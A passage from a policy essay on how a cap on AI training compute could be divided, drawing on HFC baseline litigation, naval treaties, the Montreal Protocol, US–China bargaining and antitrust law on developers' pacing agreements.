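When the cap fell from 90 to 60 percent of the national baseline in 2024, the EPA considered adding 2020 and 2021 to the period. It decided against this because the pandemic had distorted both years and new shares would disrupt the market. It also worried that companies had stockpiled HFCs in those years because they expected the law. Two companies sued. IGas, an importer that supplies refrigerant for existing equipment, argued that using the older years left out recent growth in its part of the market. RMS of Georgia, which trades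 as Choice, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its own power to the EPA.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both challenges in August 2025. Judge Pan (2025), in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, found it reasonable to exclude 2020 as an unusual year and to keep the existing shares for continuity. The EPA didn't have to reward companies for doing well during a pandemic. Congress also hadn't given the agency unlimited discretion, since the AIM Act was modelled on earlier programmes that divided permits by market share. The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear Choice's appeal in June 2026.

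The ruling gives regulators considerable freedom to choose an older base period. But Pan expressly declined to consider the EPA's argument about stockpiling, because the agency's other reasons were sufficient. A compute regulator that excluded a year only because it suspected a rush would be relying on a reason the court hasn't tested. It also couldn't point to an earlier programme for dividing compute, so Congress would be wise to state the rule in the law.

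The EPA's baseline years, 2011 to 2019, would not work for compute, because Anthropic started in 2021 and xAI in 2023, and neither would have any record from that period. Even with later years, the formula would work differently, because almost any growing AI developer's three highest years are its latest three.

### What counts as use

A training run can't be weighed the way a customs officer weighs a cylinder of refrigerant. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count all the compute they spend on a model, including failed runs and discarded versions. They would also count synthetic data, which AI models generate for training, and any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million but left out the cost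 of its teacher model, R1.

These rules are for thresholds, where developers gain by reporting too little compute. Some of the advice reverses for a baseline, because developers then gain by reporting too much. Counting failed runs towards a threshold stops developers from hiding work by calling it a failure, but counting them towards a baseline lets developers inflate their totals by starting runs they expect to abandon. Leaving failed runs out of a baseline would be unfair, though, because developers do a great deal of honest experimenting. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for a minority of spending on R&D compute.

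Casper and colleagues would also exempt compute that only reduces risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage safety work. In a historical baseline, the same exemption would penalize that work. A developer that used 10 of its 50 units of compute for safety would have a record of 40, while a competitor that used all 50 to make its models more capable would have a record of 50.

Purchases create another problem because the same compute can be counted twice. Suppose C buys synthetic data that took A 5 units of compute to generate. If both record those units, a threshold still works, but C's share of the 60-unit cap rises from 9 units to 11.4. B and D lose permits because of a sale they took no part in. Regulators would need to match the two companies' accounts and credit each unit to only one of them.

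The baseline also needs a clear rule for counting compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it using scores for those attempts. Much of this compute goes into producing the attempts, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. Suppose one developer uses 80 units for pre-training and 20 for reinforcement learning, and another does the reverse. Both have used 100 units, but a baseline that counts only pre-training would give the first developer four times as many permits.

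Regulators can make false accounting less attractive by using the same definition of training before and after the cap begins. If a developer labels the compute it uses to serve customers as training in the base year, it will need permits for that compute once the cap begins. This doesn't deter a developer from actually doing extra training in the base year and then stopping it.

Public estimates can't fill the gaps. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025, so a baseline that included 2026 would have to come from the companies' own records. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that auditors can check, with reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available. Under a shared cap, though, a company that overestimated its past compute would get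 permits that should have gone to other companies.

### Who owns the history of a rented chip

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second xAI site. Both companies could plausibly claim the compute as part of their past use, because xAI built the data centre and Anthropic is running the models.

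A company's share can depend heavily on whether the record credits chips to their owner or their user. At the end of 2025, xAI was using the equivalent of perhaps 650,000 H100s and Anthropic at least a million. Setting aside everything they have added since, if regulators count chips, xAI has 39 percent of the two companies' total by ownership but 21 percent by use.

For a cap on AI development, it seems better to credit compute to the developer that used it than to the company that owned it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so a record based on ownership would give the permits for that compute to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Alaska's halibut programme made a similar choice when it credited the catch during a boat's lease to the person renting the boat rather than its owner.

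Some compute would still be hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including the compute used for this would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. If the cap covered compute used to serve customers, regulators would have to decide whether to count it toward the company that runs a model or the one that made it.

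Once developers expect a baseline, they will also bargain over it. A cloud company could offer chips only to customers who agree to sign over their records of compute use. Regulators could refuse to recognise such agreements, at least for the base period, but a cloud company with enough market power might charge those customers more instead.

A merger could also transfer a company's record. Under grandfathering, merging wouldn't increase two companies' combined permits, but a developer that had stopped training might be worth buying just for its record. The EPA's requirement of recent activity would help prevent this. Researchers who leave A to start their own company have the opposite problem, because they keep their knowledge but not the record.

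### Making a record harder to inflate

The simplest protection is to choose base years that ended before anyone expected a cap. For AI, a baseline that ended in 2025 would predate the employees' open letter and Amodei's call for limits on the rate of progress. It also wouldn't penalize developers that have slowed down since, including Anthropic, which would lose none of its share by postponing the training of its next model. However, the shares would already be out of date when the cap began, and Anthropic would get no credit for its rapid growth in 2026. The halibut court tolerated an old record in an industry where boats' catches changed fairly slowly, but for compute, a gap of five years could leave out most of the important companies.

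When compute is growing fast, regulators who average over several years should average each year's percentage shares rather than the amounts of compute used. If they average the amounts that P and Q used over three years, P gets 47 percent, because Q's large third year outweighs the first two. If they average the yearly shares, P gets 60 percent. Averaging shares also limits the gain from gaming. If Q inflates its third-year use from 500 units to 600 and the third year alone is the baseline, Q's share rises by 4.2 percentage points. Averaging the amounts reduces that gain only to 3.7 points, while averaging the shares reduces it to 1.4.

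Audits can check developers' records against chip sales, electricity bills and cloud invoices, and a data centre landlord's accounts should match its tenant's. Audits can expose invented training runs, but not real ones carried out mainly to raise a developer's baseline. Regulators also need to decide what happens when a company successfully disputes its baseline. After New Zealand introduced fishing quotas in 1986, appeals by fishers helped raise the limit for its largest snapper fishery from about 4,700 tonnes to about 6,000. A compute regulator could keep appeals from raising the total limit by taking any increase from the other developers' shares, or from a small reserve kept for appeals.

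Developers gain less from inflating their records if their shares shrink over time. Suppose developers' grandfathered permits halve every year, and the regulator auctions the rest. D's extra unit of use, which cost 9 to run, would bring permits worth about 9 in the first year, 4.5 in the second and so on, or 18 in all. D would still profit, but much less than from a permanent share, which would be worth about 180 at an interest rate of 5 percent.

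If the baseline is also a three-year average, one extra unit in one of those years earns only a third as much, or 6, and D loses money. Neither remedy would be enough by itself in this example. Even together they might not deter a developer that values the extra training for its own sake, since its net cost would be below 9. An older base period would deter it, because D cannot now change how much compute it used in 2025.

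## Which divisions states would accept and developers could lawfully make

The EPA could impose its baseline on refrigerant companies, and the courts upheld it, but the United States and China would have to agree to their shares of a world cap. Developers in one country might find it easier to agree on shares, but their agreement would probably be illegal unless the government set the shares.

### Battleships and existing strength

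After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they wanted to pay for them. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building, scrap dozens of ships and fix the size of their battle fleets in proportion to existing strength. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed with France and Italy in February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

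The states bargained over what counted as existing strength. The Americans, who had a large building programme under way, wanted to count a half-built ship in proportion to the work already done. The Japanese wanted to count only finished ships, which would have given them about 70 percent of the American total. Hughes also listed the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship, as unfinished and due for scrapping, but the Japanese navy had commissioned it a few weeks earlier and Japan insisted on keeping it. To preserve the ratio, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, though both gave up older ships in exchange.

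Japan demanded 70 percent of American tonnage because its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender's. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent larger than Japan's, while at 60 percent it would be 67 percent larger.

American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if pressed. Japan accepted that figure in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their western Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. An American fleet of any size was less of a threat without strong bases near Japan, so the promise eased the fear that had led Japan to ask for more than a share based on past scale.

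The Washington treaty set total limits for battleships and aircraft carriers. For cruisers, it set only a ceiling of 10,000 tons per ship, so the navies competed to build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as they could afford. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser totals. The London treaty of 1930 set them, along with limits on destroyers and submarines, and allowed Japan about 70 percent as much tonnage as the United States in these smaller ships. Japanese nationalists were still furious, and one of them shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted the treaty. He died the following year. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality at the next conference and walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused. The limits lapsed at the end of that year.

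A compute cap would have the same weakness if it left out a substitute for what it covered. If it counted only large training runs, for example, governments could put more money into better algorithms or running military systems. The ratio would also go out of date much sooner than it did for battleships, which take years to build and last for decades. And nobody has an equivalent for compute of the Japanese planners' calculation. If a country with slightly more compute could use it to pull further and further ahead, its rival wouldn't feel safe with 70 percent or even 90 percent as much.

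### Two baselines for ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined past use with population. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries took their use in 1986 as the baseline and agreed to halve it by 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years before making cuts, as long as they stayed below that level. After the delay, each would have its own baseline:

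baseline = the smaller of its average use in 1995–1997 and 0.3 kg × its population

Americans used more than a kilogram each in 1986. For China, with over a billion people, the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person came to more than 300,000 tonnes, about as much as the United States had used. China never came close to that limit, averaging about 58,000 tonnes in the later period, so its baseline still depended on past use. But the delay let China increase its use and have the increase counted, which an early baseline would have prevented.

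The formula alone didn't persuade China and India, which joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for switching to other chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them another reason to join. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Dividing CFCs was easier than dividing compute would be. The parties soon decided to eliminate CFCs, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones, so the size of each country's share mattered for only a few years. There was also no fixed world total, so China's growth didn't reduce anyone else's allowance, whereas under a shared cap it would have.

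Suppose the United States uses 75 units of compute, matching its share in the Carnegie estimate, and China uses 15, which is an assumption. Montreal's per-person limit was about a quarter of American use per person. The same limit on compute would let China grow to 78 units, more than the United States uses before making any cuts. American officials could accept more refrigerators in China, but they would hardly accept that much growth in Chinese compute.

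The delay might work better for countries that aren't competing at the frontier. Brazil or Kenya could add compute for public services without threatening the two leaders. India's large population would give it a limit of about 80 units, so the parties would have to set a lower one or agree in advance whose share would shrink as India's grew.

### What the United States and China would each want

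Suppose the two countries agree to share a cap of 60 units between them. Most of the obvious rules give very different results.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---:|---:|
| Past use | 50 | 10 |
| The American–Japanese ratio of 1922 (5:3) | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Equal shares per country | 30 | 30 |
| Equal shares per person | 11.7 | 48.3 |

Negotiators often settle on an answer simply because it stands out, and the economist Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Too many answers stand out when dividing AI compute, since the United States would call past use the natural starting point and China could say the same of equal shares per person or per country.

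Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, has the same problem with its national caps on robots, except that China has the lead. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 2 million industrial robots in China in 2024, roughly five times as many as in the United States. The United States would object to caps based on existing robot counts, because they would preserve China's lead. A per-person limit would reduce that lead only a little, because China also has about four times as many people.

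China would therefore have to defend past use as the basis for limits on robots and oppose it for compute, while the United States would have to do the reverse. They could settle this by applying past use to both, so that each kept its lead, much as Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for limits on American bases. One argument for leaving robots out of the first agreement is that a long dispute over the caps, or over what counts as a robot, could delay everything else. But then the United States would have to offer China something else for accepting 10 units of compute out of 60.

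In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any terms would suit both Washington and Beijing. Plan A would give China access to advanced algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman adds that better verification can't solve this, because checking whether a country is keeping to its share doesn't give it a reason to accept that share. He also cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

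This is a strong objection, but Japan accepted an unequal share in 1922 because it expected to do worse in an unrestricted naval building race. China's answer would likewise depend on what it expects without a cap. If Chinese leaders think their compute will fall to a tenth of America's, a guaranteed fifth is attractive, but if they think it will reach half, they would do better to wait.

It isn't clear which they should expect. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead and isn't sure whether that lead will grow or shrink. The critic also lists many industries in which China leads, from batteries to power plants, and doubts that such a confident country would accept an extremely intrusive agreement to avoid falling behind. A Plan A author replied that if China catches up, the United States will have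 more reason to want a deal. That seems right, but it also means each country will want to fix the shares when it is furthest ahead.

The same critic's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about whether a new training method is safe, their presidents argue and threaten each other until one gives way. Countries end up banning whatever training methods "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. The scenario also leaves national caps to negotiation. The critic thinks that governments won't expose their economies to a rival without knowing how they would resolve disputes, and that any procedure acceptable to one side would tend to be unacceptable to the other. Plan A's author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still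 thinks the loose version would improve on the status quo.

A loose procedure is riskier for shares than for safety rules. Two governments that both fear a training method have a common interest in banning it, but under a fixed cap one can gain compute only at the other's expense. If bargaining power decides the shares, the leader will probably get something close to its past share. The Montreal Protocol avoided annual bargaining by setting the limits, the dates and the formula for later baselines in advance, and a compute treaty could do the same.

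The closest American equivalent to the concession on Pacific bases would be access to chips. A share of 22.5 units is worth little to China if it can't get enough chips to use it. Friedman includes conditional relief from export controls among the smaller steps he thinks the two countries could take first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Congress, however, is moving towards tighter controls. The House leaders of both parties now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one measure under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

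Amodei also wants to block chip shipments to China and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a secure American lead would let companies develop their models more carefully. Tighter controls might also make China more interested in a treaty, if it saw no other way to keep up. But once Congress has made a ban permanent, a president would find it hard to offer China chips in exchange for accepting a smaller share.

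### Why a private agreement would look like a cartel

Someone would have to divide the US share among American developers. If the developers did this themselves, their agreement would be subject to the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat price fixing, market division and plain limits on output as illegal per se, whatever their effects or motives, but judge restrictions that are part of a legitimate joint project under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

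Courts are strict about agreements to cut output because the sellers can profit at their customers' expense. Suppose A, B, C and D sell AI services that cost them 9 per unit of compute, and competition keeps the price at 10. They agree to cut their total from 100 units to 60, and the price rises to 16. Under grandfathering, A's profit rises from 50 to 210 and D's from 5 to 21, while customers pay a higher price and get less service. The profits would be the same even if the developers made the cut for safety.

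Shares based on past scale are also a common cartel formula, because they leave everyone's rank unchanged. In the 1990s, the leading producers of vitamins A and E fixed prices and froze their market shares at 1988 levels. A company that sold well over its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. The European Commission fined vitamin producers €855 million in 2001. A private deal among the four developers to set their shares of a cap by past scale and trade the surplus would look much the same. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Risks to Firms Lurk Inside Some AI Pricing Algorithms* notes that agreements between competitors to divide markets can be crimes. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

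Safety arguments have failed as a defence in antitrust cases before. Holland & Knight cite a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

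Developers could reasonably reply that training compute is an input and that a cap on training alone might even lower the price of AI services at first, so a court might apply the rule of reason. But customers also benefit when developers compete to improve their models, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreed slowdown as a limit on output in its own right. They think companies would be at less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own development timetable.

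By that reasoning, common safety tests are the easiest kind of coordination to defend, a ceiling on each training run would be harder, and individual quotas based on past use would be hardest. European law is also restrictive. The EU treaties specifically prohibit agreements that limit technical development, although they allow exceptions if consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

### Asking the government for permission

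Companies may ask a government to impose limits that they couldn't lawfully agree on themselves. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railways that had campaigned together for laws against their competitors in trucking. Developers could therefore lobby Congress for a compute cap, and even for grandfathering. If Congress then told a regulator to give out permits by past share, as the EPA does for refrigerants, developers would be obeying the law by keeping to their shares.

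Unofficial support from the government gives much weaker protection. In the 1930s, major oil companies agreed to buy surplus gasoline to keep prices up, and later said that federal officials had known and approved of the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that even with such approval, they would have no immunity. The precedent matters because Amodei suggested in his September essay that companies could coordinate "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Mediation alone might persuade officials not to prosecute, but customers could still sue.

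A lawsuit filed on 18 September, *Buist v. Anthropic*, already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post written by ChatGPT. The post calls the case weak on one point, because customers would struggle to show that such a recent agreement, if there was one, had harmed them.

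Existing statutes offer some antitrust protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, but Holland & Knight think it would protect a pacing agreement only in part. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Governments have used it to increase supplies in emergencies, but nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to limit compute.

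*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Amodei described his own request as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Both could be right, because talking about safety is very different from dividing a fixed amount of compute.

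Officials have mostly been unreceptive. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern.

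The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. One model is a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC assured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development, output or release timing. Developers can also describe a specific plan to the department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would help with joint testing, but it's hard to imagine one for quotas based on past use.

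Lawyers outside government seem to agree. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over waivers suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One expert, citing the engineers' case, objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against other benefits.

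According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Congress came closest to acting earlier in 2026, when senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. No exemption appears to have become law by early December. The federal bills that Tam describes in *United States* would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none has passed. Amodei's November proposals would need a much smaller waiver than his September ones because they rely on rules that Congress would impose on everyone.

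### Whether incumbents are protecting themselves

Ferguson complained that the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. Some lawmakers have raised the same worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

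David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a more specific objection to Amodei's November plan. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes him as saying that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and tests, but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. Exempting small models would address much of this objection, though safety advocates worry that some of those models are dangerous too.

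Incumbents may also gain by shaping the standards. The newsletter AI Central argues this about the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. It says the signatories already have all the controls in the accord, so if Congress later makes them compulsory, the signatories will comply from the first day while other companies will have to build them from nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked to slow it down.

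But employees of these companies, who stand to gain less, say much the same thing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 of them had signed the open letter on pacing. They argue that competition stops any single company from slowing down. If so, a company would ask for a rule that also bound its competitors whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or only wanted to hold them back, so the request alone is little evidence of its motive.

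Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and plans to add more than 100. It also intends to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build later ones. Amodei thinks the law should require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which is much longer than Anthropic's voluntary delay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

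The danger could be real even if support for a limit is self-interested. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, opposed regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. It was in a good position to sell the replacements, and some Europeans suspected that American enthusiasm for a treaty was commercial. They may have been partly right about DuPont's motives, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

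How much incumbents gain from a limit depends much more on its form than on its existence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Such a ban would hurt the leading developers most, because they are closest to building it. A well-funded newcomer can afford safety tests, but under grandfathering without a reserve it could not earn a permit however much it spent on safety.

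Such quotas can be hard to remove once governments enforce them. From the 1930s, US federal law limited tobacco production through quotas based on how much farms had grown. Many quota owners eventually stopped growing tobacco and rented their quotas to growers. The system lasted until 2004, when Congress bought out the growers and quota owners for about $10 billion.

If a large developer supported a compute cap, the best test of its motives would be which rule it favored for dividing the compute. Supporting an auction, or a reserve big enough for a newcomer's training run, would go against its own interests. Amodei and OpenAI have so far avoided the question, because neither of their November proposals would divide a fixed total.
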